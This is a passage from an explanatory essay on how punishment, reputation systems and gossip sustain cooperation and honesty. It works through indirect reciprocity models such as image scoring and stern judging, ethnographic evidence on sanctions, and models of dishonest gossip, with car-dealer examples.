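Larger societies pay specialists such as the police to punish, but an enforcer strong enough to punish cheats is also strong enough to take his clients' money and do nothing. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023, *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*) showed in a model that enforcers can police each other if they use a reputation system to identify and sanction colleagues who fail to punish.

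### Punishing as a sign of good character

A punisher may also make up for the losses by gaining the trust of people who are watching. Jordan and colleagues (2016) assume that some people gain more than others from being trustworthy. For example, a shopkeeper who expects to serve the same town for thirty years gains more than a travelling salesman. The same circumstances often give people more to gain from deterring bad behaviour in others, so trustworthy people lose less on balance by punishing. Observers can then reasonably take a punisher to be trustworthy.

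To test this, Jordan and colleagues ran a two-stage game. In the first stage, one player decided whether to share money with another, and a third player, the Signaller, could pay to punish anyone who refused. In the second, a new player, the Chooser, decided how much money to send to the Signaller. The researchers tripled this amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return. Choosers sent more to Signallers who had punished, and those Signallers did return more. In a further experiment, the difference in what Choosers gave was 16 percentage points. It fell to 3 points when the second stage was a different game, in which Choosers had reason to give more to someone likely to retaliate. Punishers therefore gained much more from looking trustworthy than from looking dangerous.

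In the example of the ten households, the one that sues ends up 100 dollars worse off, unless its neighbours trust it more afterwards and that trust is worth more than 100 dollars. But helping people is a better way to earn trust. When Signallers in the 2016 experiment could also help someone directly, they punished less often, and Choosers took punishment as weaker evidence of trustworthiness. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) reports that people spent more on both helping and punishing when somebody was watching, but the increase was larger for helping. Observers also preferred helpers more strongly than punishers, perhaps because a person may punish out of spite. And according to *Both Loved and Feared* (2014), punishing may improve the reputation only of dominant individuals, who are not necessarily the ones a dealer has cheated.

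Words alone can bring some of the same benefit. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* (2025) cites experiments by Jordan and colleagues in which people thought better of someone who condemned a wrong than of someone who said they never did it. So a dealer who complains about dishonest dealers may win more trust than one who calls himself honest. This gives honest people a reason to condemn liars, which helps with the second-order problem, but a liar can condemn lying just as easily.

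Most of these experiments are about selfishness, not lying, but in *Nudging enforcers* (2023), participants could punish someone who had misreported the roll of a die at another player's expense. The punishment depended on the size of the lie and its result. People regarded a lie that gave the liar an unfair advantage as less acceptable than one that made the players' chances more equal. Learning about other people's behaviour and opinions also changed how much participants punished. Punishers who respond to harm in this way will do little to punish a dealer whose false claims hurt nobody they can see.

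### How people punish in small societies

*The moral consequences of social selection* (Boehm, 2014) surveys 50 societies of mobile hunter-gatherers, which had no police or courts. Boehm chose them because most people probably lived in similar groups during the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. In 24 of the societies, ethnographers had reported that the group killed one of its own members for an offence. Of the 45 reports of such killings, 21 concerned people who intimidated the group, mostly through sorcery or repeated murder. Only two concerned what Boehm calls cunning deviance, one a theft and the other cheating when the group shared meat. No report lists lying as the reason, although two mention betraying the group to outsiders and seven give no reason.

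Boehm also examined lesser sanctions in ten of these societies and found that theft was punishable in all ten, but lying and cheating in only about half. People mostly dealt with a face-to-face cheat individually, by avoiding him. This fits poorly with the claim in *Human Social Evolution* that small groups effectively police and punish lies that exploit others. Avoidance could still do a liar in such a group great harm, since he depends on others for food when he is ill or injured.

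Shaming and ostracism are much more frequent than killing, according to Boehm. They also take less effort and risk, especially when a whole band acts together and each person bears only a small part of both. Much of the enforcement probably happens through talk. Boehm cites an observation by Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who studied the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, that other people's reputations are a favourite subject of hunter-gatherers' everyday conversation.

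In a 2012 article on punishment experiments, the philosopher Francesco Guala based an objection on this pattern. He argued that people readily pay to punish strangers in the laboratory, but that there is little evidence of them doing so in everyday life. Sanctions in small societies tend to place little burden on each punisher, or groups organise them to share the burden. If he is right, the experiments show that people will pay to punish under unusual conditions, but they provide little evidence about what holds real communities together.

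Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*. They coded 3,961 passages from ethnographies of 60 mostly non-industrial societies, and found punishment by people other than the victim in about 94 per cent of the societies and retaliation by victims in about 67 per cent. Third-party punishment is therefore common outside the laboratory. But they count gossip, ridicule, exclusion and institutional penalties as punishment, and they include statements about what people ought to do as well as accounts of what they did. Guala could accept these findings, because they don't show that individuals gave up much to punish others.

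The Turkana are a harder case for him, since their informal sanctions sustain participation in warfare, where men risk their lives. Another reply is that a threat that works is rarely carried out. If a dealer knows that the whole town would turn on him, he won't lie, and a visitor will never see anyone punish him. The visitor would also see no punishment if nobody in the town was willing to punish liars and the dealer's lies had not been found out. Where the ethnographies of Boehm's ten societies mention no punishment for lying, they don't settle which explanation is right, because, as Boehm points out, the ethnographic record is far from complete.

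## How reputation lets strangers punish

A stranger who has heard that a dealer lies can punish him by buying her car elsewhere. She needs to know how he treated other people, but she doesn't need to sue him or to have been his victim. Researchers have mostly studied how this kind of punishment supports generosity, not honesty. Their usual model is the donation game, which people and, more recently, AI agents have also played in experiments. In each round, two members of a large group are picked at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor may pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. The two will probably never meet again, so a donor who thinks only of the present round refuses.

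Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, gave every player an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A player's strategy is the lowest score another player can have and still get their help. In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 interactions each per generation, and those who did well left more offspring with the same strategy. By generation 166, every player helped anyone whose score was zero or higher. Helping benefited players because it made people other than the recipient more willing to help them.

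### How much strangers must know

Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and let donors who don't know it give the recipient the benefit of the doubt. Theorists call players who help everyone except known refusers discriminators, and players who never help defectors. Now put one defector into a large group of discriminators, and give each player one turn as donor and one as recipient. A discriminator pays c and receives b, which leaves b − c. The defector pays nothing and receives b only from donors who don't know his record, so he gets b(1 − q) on average. Discriminators do better if

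b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, donors must know more than a third of the records they need. If they know only a fifth (q = 0.2), a defector gets 2.4 and a discriminator 2, so the defector does better. If q is 0.5, the defector gets only 1.5. The rule, q > c/b, has the same form as the car dealer's condition, g < p × L, because the defector gains c by refusing and risks losing b with probability q. Nowak and Sigmund also compare it to Hamilton's rule in biology, by which animals help relatives if their relatedness exceeds c/b, with acquaintance in place of kinship.

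The payoffs in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) imply that with q at 0.5, and b and c as before, discriminators outdo defectors only if they make up more than half of the group. A few discriminators among many defectors keep helping people whose records they don't know and get little back. With q at 0.8, one discriminator in eight players is enough. Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), because a defector needs time to acquire a bad name. That is 5 rounds if q is 0.5 and about 2.4 if q is 0.8.

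Reputation has a harder time sustaining cooperation in large groups. In another of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten randomly chosen players saw each interaction, and only they and the recipient changed their opinion of the donor. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population over time in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

### Why refusing a defector backfires

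Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a defector loses a point, just as she would for refusing a generous person. Nowak and Sigmund themselves pointed out this flaw.

In their simplified version, a player's reputation depends only on her last act as donor. Suppose Ann meets a man who she knows refused to help somebody. If she refuses him, she saves 1, but anyone who knows about it will then refuse her, so she loses 3 with probability q. She does better to help him whenever q is more than a third, which is also the condition for generosity to be worthwhile at all. The chance that others will know what she did gives Ann the same reason to help defectors as to help good people, and if everyone acts on it, defectors go unpunished. This is the second-order problem again, with a damaged reputation in place of the 300-dollar lawsuit.

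The flaw in image scoring stays hidden as long as nobody makes mistakes, because a group of discriminators then contains no one to refuse. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later models, by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd, in which image scoring breaks down once players sometimes fail to give help they meant to give. A player who fails in this way gets a bad reputation, the next donor refuses to help him and gets one too, and bad reputations spread among people who all meant well.

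Image scoring was unstable even in Nowak and Sigmund's own simulations once they allowed random changes of strategy. When there were no defectors, players who helped everyone did as well as discriminators, so these unconditional helpers could become more common by chance. Defectors then spread by exploiting the unconditional helpers, until discriminators drove the defectors out and the cycle began again.

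### Justified refusals

The remedy is to judge a refusal by the reputation of the person refused. An assessment rule determines which acts earn a good or bad reputation. The table shows four of the rules that *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) compares, with the reputation a donor has after each act.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
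|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Under simple standing and stern judging, Ann can refuse to help the defector and keep her good reputation, so punishing him saves her 1 and does her no harm. Under stern judging, she would even lose her good reputation by helping him. The Turkana similarly disapprove of people who leave an offender unpunished.

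In the early 2000s, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically through rules that use the earlier reputations of both donor and recipient. There are 256 ways to assess a donor and 16 ways to decide when to help, which makes 4,096 combinations. Only eight, now called the leading eight, kept almost everyone helping and withstood any rare newcomer with a different strategy. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight.

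*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what the leading eight rules have in common. Good people help one another and stay good by doing so, and anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse to help a bad one without losing her reputation, and a bad person can become good again by helping a good one. The rules differ on whether helping a bad person is bad and on how two bad people should treat each other.

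It is less clear whether people judge this way. Glynatsi and colleagues find human behaviour largely consistent with these principles but call the evidence on justified punishment mixed. If onlookers think worse of anyone who refuses to help, whatever the reason, then punishers damage their own reputations, which is the flaw of image scoring.

### When opinions diverge

The leading eight passed their test under public assessment, where everyone shares one opinion of each person. Under private assessment, opinions can differ, and a single error can spread even among people who follow the same rule.

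Suppose four neighbours, Ann, Ben, Cora and Dan, use stern judging and begin in good standing. Cora mistakenly thinks Ben refused to help somebody, so she alone considers him bad. Ann then helps Ben. Ben and Dan approve, but Cora now considers Ann bad too, for helping someone bad. When Ann needs help, Cora refuses, as the rule requires. The others consider Ann good, so they now consider Cora bad. Dan then refuses to help Cora, which Ann and Ben think is justified, but Cora now considers him bad as well. All four have applied the rule correctly since the first mistake. Under simple standing, Cora would not have thought worse of Ann for helping Ben, and the trouble might have ended there.

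Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated this on a larger scale. Their players kept private lists of who was good and who was bad, saw 90 per cent of other people's interactions and misread 5 per cent of those. In one group of 90, a third followed one of the leading eight rules, a third always helped and a third never did. When the rule was stern judging, its followers came to regard half of those who never helped as good, and also only half of one another, so reputation no longer distinguished the two. Some of the rules, including stern judging, can leave a group permanently split into two camps whose members think well only of their own side.

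Morsky and colleagues proved that reputations under each of these rules settle at a single stable level. The table shows that level, calculated from their equations, for a group made up entirely of discriminators, if 5 per cent of attempts to help fail and observers assign the wrong reputation 5 per cent of the time. It gives a sense of how much private opinions matter.

| Assessment rule | In good standing, public assessment | In good standing, private assessment |
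|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | 34% |
| Shunning | 34% | 5% |
| Simple standing | 91% | 76% |
| Stern judging | 91% | 50% |

This group has no defectors, so every bad reputation in the table is undeserved. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so private opinions don't affect it. Among the other three rules, simple standing loses least when opinions become private, because helping doesn't give a donor a bad reputation, whatever observers think of the recipient.

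Simple standing did badly when Hilbe and colleagues let players copy successful strategies, with b five times c. The population consisted of defectors more than 99 per cent of the time. Under this rule a defector recovers his good name by refusing to help another bad person, which is easy once there are many defectors. Only consistent standing, which works like stern judging except that two bad people should help each other, could compete, but players still rarely helped more than about 65 per cent of the time.

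Forgiveness helps sustain cooperation in games between the same two players. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* reports a simulation of forgiveness for the leading eight. Occasionally forgiving a person's bad reputation reduced cooperation, because people decided privately whom to forgive and so disagreed more about reputations. Occasionally helping people in bad standing did less harm but still seldom improved cooperation.

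Finer judgments did better. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the labels good and bad with a score from −5 to +5, so one misread act lowers a person's score by a point but usually doesn't change how others treat her. Four of the leading eight then evolved readily, and three of them made up more than 80 per cent of the population over time. Neither simple standing nor stern judging was among the four. People might also reconcile their opinions by gossiping, if the gossip is true, or they can disregard what they hear about others. In the model in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021), successful players use third-party information only if it is reliable enough, and otherwise trust their own experience. The taxi company can do that with a dealer it buys from every month,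 but a tourist has no experience to go on.

### Hidden refusals and costly punishment

Recent work has made the effect of errors more precise, mostly for public assessment. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact conditions for errors of any size. For stern judging, cooperation is stable if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − h)(1 − f)(1 − 2m)].

Here h is the share of refusals that observers mistake for help, f the share of attempts to help that fail, and m the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation. If f and m are both 5 per cent and observers recognise every refusal, b must be at least 1.17 times c for cooperation to last. If observers mistake half of all refusals for help, b must be at least 2.34 times c, and if they mistake 70 per cent, 3.9 times. A group in which b is three times c would therefore stop cooperating at some value of h between 50 and 70 per cent. Glynatsi and colleagues note that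 h may be large because defectors have a reason to deceive bystanders.

Missing information doesn't always make cooperation harder, however. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared two kinds of missing information. In the first, observers see only some of a donor's acts, and the donor's reputation stays the same when they miss one. This doesn't affect the conditions for cooperation. If observers see one act in four, each reputation lasts four times as long on average and so matters four times as much. In the second, donors sometimes don't know the recipient's reputation and have to treat him as unknown. This does make cooperation harder, and under a rule like stern judging, q must again exceed c/b.

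Kim and Murase's result on missed acts depends on everyone learning of an act once anyone observes it. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with ten onlookers, opinions were private and cooperation suffered in large groups. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (2013) that players who defect only some of the time can defeat otherwise stable strategies if others don't witness every act.

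Costly punishment can help if refusals are hard to see. Suppose a donor can give up 1 to take 2 away from a recipient in bad standing, and loses her own good standing if she doesn't. A recipient in bad standing then loses 5 a turn, the 3 he fails to receive plus the 2 taken from him. If 70 per cent of refusals pass for help and there are no other errors, a defector loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average by refusing, which is more than the 1 he saves. Without the punishment he would lose only 0.9, so he would refuse. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) finds that rules of this kind are the most efficient stable ones under a broad range of conditions, particularly when refusals are hard to detect. Kim and Murase found a similar advantage where reputations are sometimes unknown.

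According to Kim and Murase, when reputations are inaccurate, people punish so often that the group can end up worse off than if nobody ever helped. Punishment works best where observers miss refusals to help but rarely accuse innocent people. People must also accept a loss to punish strangers, and Guala doubts that they often do so outside the laboratory.

### From help to belief

None of these donation games includes a statement that could be false. Players earn reputations for generosity, and a generous person may still lie. To apply the models to honesty, the act that earns a reputation must be a statement that somebody can check, and the help that others withhold must be belief or trade. A dealer who quotes the true fuel economy gives up the gain from lying, g, much as a donor gives up c. In return, the next buyer believes him and pays what the car is worth.

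Boyd and Mathew's argument about third-party monitoring concerns outsiders who punish dishonest speakers. Most models of lying leave reputation out. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) simulates a game in which a sender reports the result of a die to a receiver, signals are free and nobody can punish. Senders learned to tell the truth when a lie would have hurt both sides, but otherwise honesty could thrive or disappear depending on the payoffs. Schmid and colleagues (2021) mention two studies in which players fake their own reputations or misreport other people's. Players in those studies respond by ignoring information from outsiders.

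Honesty is harder to police than generosity because a refusal is visible at once, while a lie looks like the truth until somebody checks it. The dealer loses trade only if someone exposes the lie, with probability p, and the next buyer has heard about it, with probability q. If that buyer's trust is worth b to him, he tells the truth when his gain from lying, g, is less than p × q × b. Suppose g is 1 and b is 3, the same values c and b had before. If every lie comes to light and half of all buyers know the dealer's record, he loses 1.5 on average by lying, so he is honest. If only half of all lies come to light and still only half of buyers know his record, he loses 0.75, so he lies. His bad name would have to last for two buyers instead of one to bring the loss back to 1.5.

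Kim and Murase's result suggests that the penalty for lying might stay as strong when buyers check fewer claims, because a reputation that people seldom update lasts longer. This holds only if an unchecked claim leaves the speaker's reputation unchanged. If buyers instead count every claim that nobody has disproved as true, an undetected lie improves the liar's reputation, just as a refusal to help does when observers mistake it for help. Checking fewer claims then does weaken the penalty. A cautious buyer should therefore give a dealer no credit for an unchecked claim, such as that the last owner drove gently.

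Punishing liars is in one respect easier than punishing selfish people. A buyer who avoids a known liar protects herself, and because she makes no statement, she doesn't damage her own reputation for honesty. Simple scoring of true and false statements can work here, even though image scoring fails for helping, where refusing to help a selfish person lowers the refuser's own score. The same problem arises with honesty only if people punish a liar by lying to him. Observers then need something like standing to decide whether the lie is justified.

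Forgiveness, however, is riskier. In the donation game, a person with a bad reputation regains a good one by helping somebody, which always costs him c, but a liar can often tell the truth without giving anything up. If one true statement restored his reputation, a dealer caught lying about fuel economy could recover by correctly stating the colour of the next car. An honesty score should therefore give most weight to true statements made when the speaker had a reason to lie, such as admitting that a car uses a lot of fuel.

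### When a false statement is a mistake

An honest speaker can also say something false. The dealer may have copied a wrong figure from the previous owner's papers. The closest counterpart in the donation game is a person who meant to help but couldn't. Under stern judging, such failures raise the necessary ratio of b to c only modestly. If they happen 20 per cent of the time and there are no other errors, b must be 1.25 times c. Speech is harder to judge, because telling a mistake from a lie means working out what the speaker knew.

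Observers can allow for error instead of treating every falsehood as a lie. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* applies this approach to judgments of generosity. Suppose nine dealers in ten are sincere but get one figure in ten wrong, while the tenth is a liar who gives a false figure six times in ten. After one false figure, the chance that a dealer is a liar rises from 10 to 40 per cent, so a town that shunned him immediately would be wrong more often than right. After a second, the chance is 80 per cent. This is a reason to keep graded scores for honesty as well as generosity.

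Graded scores let dealers get away with some lies, since a dealer who lies one time in ten looks as reliable as a sincere one who makes mistakes that often. Buyers who judge him privately may also agree that a figure was false but disagree about whether he knew it. Under a rule like stern judging, each side would then think badly of buyers who treat him differently than they do. The direction of the errors offers some evidence of intent, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a car look worse than it is, while lies will nearly always make it look better.

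## What keeps gossip itself honest

Most people who avoid a dishonest car dealer have never tested his claims about fuel economy. They heard about him from someone else, who could have told a false story just as easily as a true one. That person may also have a reason to lie. A rival dealer can win customers by calling an honest competitor a liar, and a dealer's brother may deny a true story. So gossip, the usual remedy for dishonest cheap talk, is itself cheap talk, often from people with a conflict of interest. Other people could punish false gossip, but most of them would hear of it only through more gossip, which would also need something to keep it honest.

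False gossip harms its victims and also makes honesty less worthwhile. A dealer who tells the truth can still lose business because of a rival's false stories, just as he can because of customers' honest mistakes, so he gains less by not lying.

### Judging the people who judge

Odouard and Price (2022), in *Tit for Tattling*, looked for conditions under which gossip and cooperation could sustain each other, without assuming that anyone tells the truth. In their first model, everyone meets a new partner in each round and can give up some payoff to give the partner a larger benefit. Each player then tags the partner with a 0 or 1, which the next partner sees and which replaces any earlier tag. The players follow stern judging, with 1 for a good reputation and 0 for a bad one. From the second round on, everyone has a 1 and helps.

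Honest tagging is not stable in this model, because a player's payoff depends on how she acts and how her partners act towards her, but never on the tags she gives. Odouard and Price describe a "pushover" who gives everybody a 1 and does exactly as well as an honest tagger. In a group where everyone helps, the two are indistinguishable, since the honest tagger also gives only 1s. Pushovers can therefore become common by chance, as unconditional helpers can under image scoring, and a selfish player will then often get a 1 whatever she does.

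In the second model, some players in each round watch as observers instead of playing. Each observer sees what one player did and how that player tagged her partner, then tags the player 1 if the observer agrees with that tag and 0 if not. A player who gives no tag when she should have also gets a 0, so keeping quiet is as risky as lying. Observers can themselves be observed and tagged in the same way. Long chains of observers are rare, but nobody knows whether she is being watched, so anyone who tags dishonestly risks losing her next partner's help.

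Catching the pushover also requires occasional mistakes, because nobody would deserve a 0 in a group that never erred. When players sometimes refuse to help by mistake, she gives a 1 to someone who should have a 0, and an observer may catch her. Odouard and Price proved that with observers and mistakes, any departure from the rule lowers a player's payoff, provided that mistakes are rare enough, observers are few enough and players care enough about the future.

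The table applies their formulas to a case where helping takes 1 from the helper's payoff and adds 3 to the recipient's. Players make mistakes in 5 per cent of their acts and 5 per cent of their tags, and a payoff loses a tenth of its value for each round of delay.

| Share of players who observe | Average loss from giving a false tag | Average loss from refusing a partner tagged 1 |
|---|---|---|
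| 10% | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.67 | about 0 |
| 50% | 0.71 | a gain of 0.29 |

Adding observers makes false tags riskier, but it also makes selfishness safer, because an observer's tag replaces the one the partner gave. A selfish player who tags her partner correctly may therefore still get a 1. With these numbers, it becomes profitable to refuse once observers make up more than about 40 per cent of the group.

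In the model, even a loss of 0.21 is enough to keep tagging honest because a false tag brings no benefit. Odouard and Price point out that players have no reason to smear or flatter anyone, since only their own reputations affect their payoffs. A rival dealer, however, does have a reason to smear a competitor. If a false 0 on a competitor were worth more than 0.67 to a player, which is less than the cost of helping once, no number of observers could deter it without also making selfishness advantageous. So the model explains why people would gossip truthfully when they have nothing to gain from lying, but people who gossip about competitors often do stand to gain a lot.

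A one-bit tag also passes on a verdict without the facts behind it. This saves effort, because a player can judge her partner without knowing the history of everyone he has met. But it spreads bad judgment. When someone with strange standards tags others, people with ordinary standards act on her verdicts, whereas if people relied only on what they saw themselves, her standards would affect only her own decisions.

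### How gossip brings opinions together

Honest people can also fall out over gossip. Under private assessment, a single mistake by Cora set four well-meaning neighbours against each other. Theorists have often assumed that gossip resolves such disagreements. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip this would take.

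In their model, people first judge each donor privately, and each observer may have seen a different act. Then, in each round of gossip, everyone asks a randomly chosen person about each member of the group and adopts that person's opinion. Gossip multiplies the chance that two people disagree about a third by e^(−τ), where τ is the number of rounds divided by the size of the group. In a group of 100, 100 rounds leave about 37 per cent of the original disagreement.

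Without any gossip, a group that uses stern judging always ends up full of defectors. Enough gossip lets discriminators hold out, on two conditions. Write B for b/c, and let f and m again stand for the rates of failed help and wrong assessments. Then B must exceed

B₀ = 1 / [(1 − f)(1 − 2m)],

which is also the condition under public assessment if observers recognise every refusal, and τ must exceed

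τ* = ln { [2 − B / (B − 1/(2(1 − m)))] × B / (B − B₀) }.

Kawakatsu and colleagues also considered gossip in which people may consult one common source instead of asking each other. If each person does so with probability Q, the effect is the same as peer-to-peer gossip of length −ln(1 − Q²). The table shows the minimum of each kind when f and m are both 5 per cent.

| Benefit of help, as a multiple of its cost | Rounds of gossip in a group of 100 | Rounds of gossip in a group of 1,000 | Or chance that each person asks the common source |
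|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 or less | no number is enough | no number is enough | no chance is enough |
| 1.5 | 74 | 735 | 72% |
| 2 | 44 | 437 | 60% |
| 3 | 25 | 255 | 47% |
| 5 | 14 | 141 | 36% |

If b is three times c, each member of a group of 100 must ask about every other member roughly 25 times before anyone makes a fresh observation. A group ten times larger needs ten times as many rounds, because a random conversation does less to bring a large group into agreement. A common source works equally well in a group of any size, which may be one reason towns have newspapers and arbitrators. But a town that relies on one source depends entirely on that source's honesty.

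Gossip in this model can lead people to agree on a false opinion. When Cora alone thinks badly of Ben, her three neighbours can set her right, but she can also persuade them. Copying does not, on average, change how many of the four think badly of Ben, so if they keep asking each other until they all agree, they will end up agreeing with Cora one time in four. In that case they may refuse to help Ben without quarrelling among themselves, although he did nothing wrong.

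Kawakatsu and colleagues then let people garble what they heard. The more often people garble gossip at random, the larger b must be relative to c for them to cooperate, even if they gossip endlessly. The effect of biased gossip depends on the assessment rule. Under stern judging, a tendency to turn bad reports into good ones helps cooperation. A tendency to turn good reports into bad ones hurts it if people rarely garble reports. If they garble them often, a slight tendency hurts but a strong one helps. Gossip with a strong enough bias in either direction can even work better than accurate gossip, because errors that all go the same way leave people in agreement. Under simple standing and shunning, a bias towards bad reports only makes cooperation harder.

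Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, derived the same critical amount of gossip by starting from how closely people's opinions match. Suppose Ann has to decide whether to help Ben while Cora watches, and Cora will judge Ann based on what Cora thinks of Ben. If opinions are statistically independent, Ann can't infer Cora's opinion from her own, so she gains nothing by acting on hers and does best either to help everyone or to help no one. Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable in such a group, meaning that some other strategy can always spread. When opinions match closely enough, Ann can predict Cora's opinion from her own, and helping only people she considers good can be her best choice.

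Kawakatsu and colleagues had tested discriminators only against players who always help and players who never do. Murase and Hilbe strengthened this result by showing that, above the critical amount of gossip, discriminators withstand newcomers with any rule for deciding whom to help. Under stern judging, watching the same events is a poor substitute for gossip. Even if everyone sees every act and misjudges only 2 per cent of them, opinions match no better than chance and cooperation is unstable however large the benefit.

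But Murase and Hilbe did not consider newcomers who judge people differently, and neither group of researchers included newcomers who lie for their own gain. In both models, gossip supports cooperation by making people agree. Agreement alone does not keep people honest, because a dealer has a reason to quote true figures only if his reputation depends on whether he does. If the whole town believes an invented story about him, everyone agrees, but he no longer gains anything by being honest.

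### Why anyone gossips

Kawakatsu and colleagues also assume that everyone gossips equally often. But real gossip takes time and can make enemies, while the information mostly benefits the people who hear it. This raises the same second-order problem as punishment, because each person would rather leave the warning to someone else. Pan, Hsiao and colleagues argue in *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (2024) that gossipers do gain, because others treat them better.

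The simulation summarised in *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, uses a game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains 3. Each player either gossips or doesn't, and follows one of six strategies for deciding whether to cooperate. According to the summary, about 90 per cent of players ended up gossiping, and 78 per cent cooperated. "Exploitive" players, who cooperate only with partners they think they can't easily take advantage of, were the most common at 57 per cent. Another 18 per cent were opportunists, who cooperate only with gossipers. "Virtuous" players, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, came third.

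Gossip spread when players could adjust their behaviour to protect their reputations, because opportunists then began to treat gossipers well, and gossipers thrived. When players could learn from gossip but did not protect their reputations, gossipers did no better than others, since everyone benefited from the information. In the same way, a dealer who lies to tourists may quote honestly to a hairdresser because she talks to half the town. As gossip spreads, he behaves honestly towards a growing number of people without becoming an honest man.

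Players in the simulation chose whether to gossip and how to cooperate, but they could not choose to lie. Stanford University (2024) reports that cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate, and in an article from the University of Maryland, co-author Dana Nau calls gossip useful "assuming the information is honest". The simulation therefore explains why people would pass on information, but assumes that information is honest.

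The hairdresser's advantage would keep her only partly honest. If she slandered the dealer no matter how he treated her, he would have nothing to gain by treating her well, so she has a reason not to slander him at random. But she would keep her advantage if she praised every dealer who was honest with her, even those who cheated everyone else. A gossiper can also profit by offering to keep quiet about what she knows.

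### Who gains by lying

Nakamaru and Kawata (2004) and Seki and Nakamaru (2016) studied false rumours. As Kawakatsu and colleagues summarise their work, people who spread false information can do better than honest gossipers under certain conditions, although dishonest gossip tends to undermine cooperation. The 2016 model includes several kinds of false information and listeners who assess what they hear. In a 2022 simulation, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, listeners don't judge a gossiper's reliability, and gossip helps cooperation only when the gossipers mean well.

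Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021) explain in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* why these results differ from those on garbled gossip. Researchers who treat falsehood as noise fix its level in advance, and cooperation usually survives if that level is low. But lying is a strategy, so it spreads if it benefits the liar. Wu and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation by Számadó and two co-authors to support the view that dishonest gossip can threaten cooperation even if it is rare at first.

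To find out when lying pays, Wu and colleagues give the gossiper a stake in each of the other two people. A stake of 0.5 in someone means that the gossiper gains half of whatever that person gains. A negative stake means that the gossiper gains when the other person loses, as a rival does. The gossiper compares what happens to the listener and the person discussed if she tells the truth with what happens if she lies, and weights each difference by her stake. She does best by telling the truth if

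(stake in listener × what the truth gains the listener) + (stake in person discussed × what the truth gains that person) > 0.

A buyer asks around about the dealer. If he is dishonest, a true warning saves her 500 dollars and costs him 500. If he is honest, a true recommendation leads to a sale worth 100 dollars to each of them. The table shows how many dollars a speaker gains by telling the truth instead of lying.

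| Speaker | Stake in the buyer | Stake in the dealer | If the dealer is dishonest | If the dealer is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's friend | 0.5 | 0 | 250 | 50 |
| Dealer's brother | 0.1 | 0.5 | −200 | 60 |
| Rival dealer | 0.1 | −0.5 | 300 | −40 |
| Buyer's enemy | −0.5 | 0 | −250 | −50 |

The brother always praises the dealer and the rival always condemns him, so each is truthful only when the truth suits his own interests. Wu and colleagues derive a rule from such cases that a speaker should always be honest if the truth helps people whose success benefits her and harms people whose failure benefits her, and should always lie if the truth does the opposite. If the truth would both help and hurt her, her choice depends on which effect is larger. Mistakes about the stakes or the payoffs matter mostly when the two effects are nearly equal.

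Goodwill can also lead people to lie. Suppose the listener is deciding whether to give up 1 so that a selfish man gains 3. A speaker with an equal stake in both does better by falsely giving the man a good name, because if she told the truth, the listener would save 1 but the man would miss out on 3. Like the pushover's tags, her kindness protects the people whom reputation should punish. Similarly, a speaker with no stake in an offender may hide his offence from a friend, because the friend would spend money on punishing him. For example, a woman might tell her sister that the dealer made an honest mistake because she knows her sister would otherwise start a 300-dollar lawsuit.

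Wu and colleagues assume that the listener believes whatever she hears, and they leave out possible damage to the speaker's own reputation. Both assumptions make lying look more attractive than it is when listeners are cautious or likely to find out. The analysis is therefore best read as a list of situations in which gossip needs some safeguard.

### Safeguards against false gossip

A listener who knows the speaker's stakes can often tell which statements to believe. In the table, the rival would condemn the dealer whether or not the dealer was honest, so the buyer learns nothing from his condemnation. The buyer would learn a lot from praise by the rival or a warning from the brother. But the rival's condemnation is true whenever the dealer is dishonest, and the rival may know more about the local car trade than anyone else. A buyer who ignores him misses his true warnings too, just as the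 employer who stopped listening to Sally missed her true claims.

The buyer also has to know who the speaker is and what he wants. A rival can hide his interest by telling his story to a customer with no connection to either dealer, who repeats it to her in good faith.

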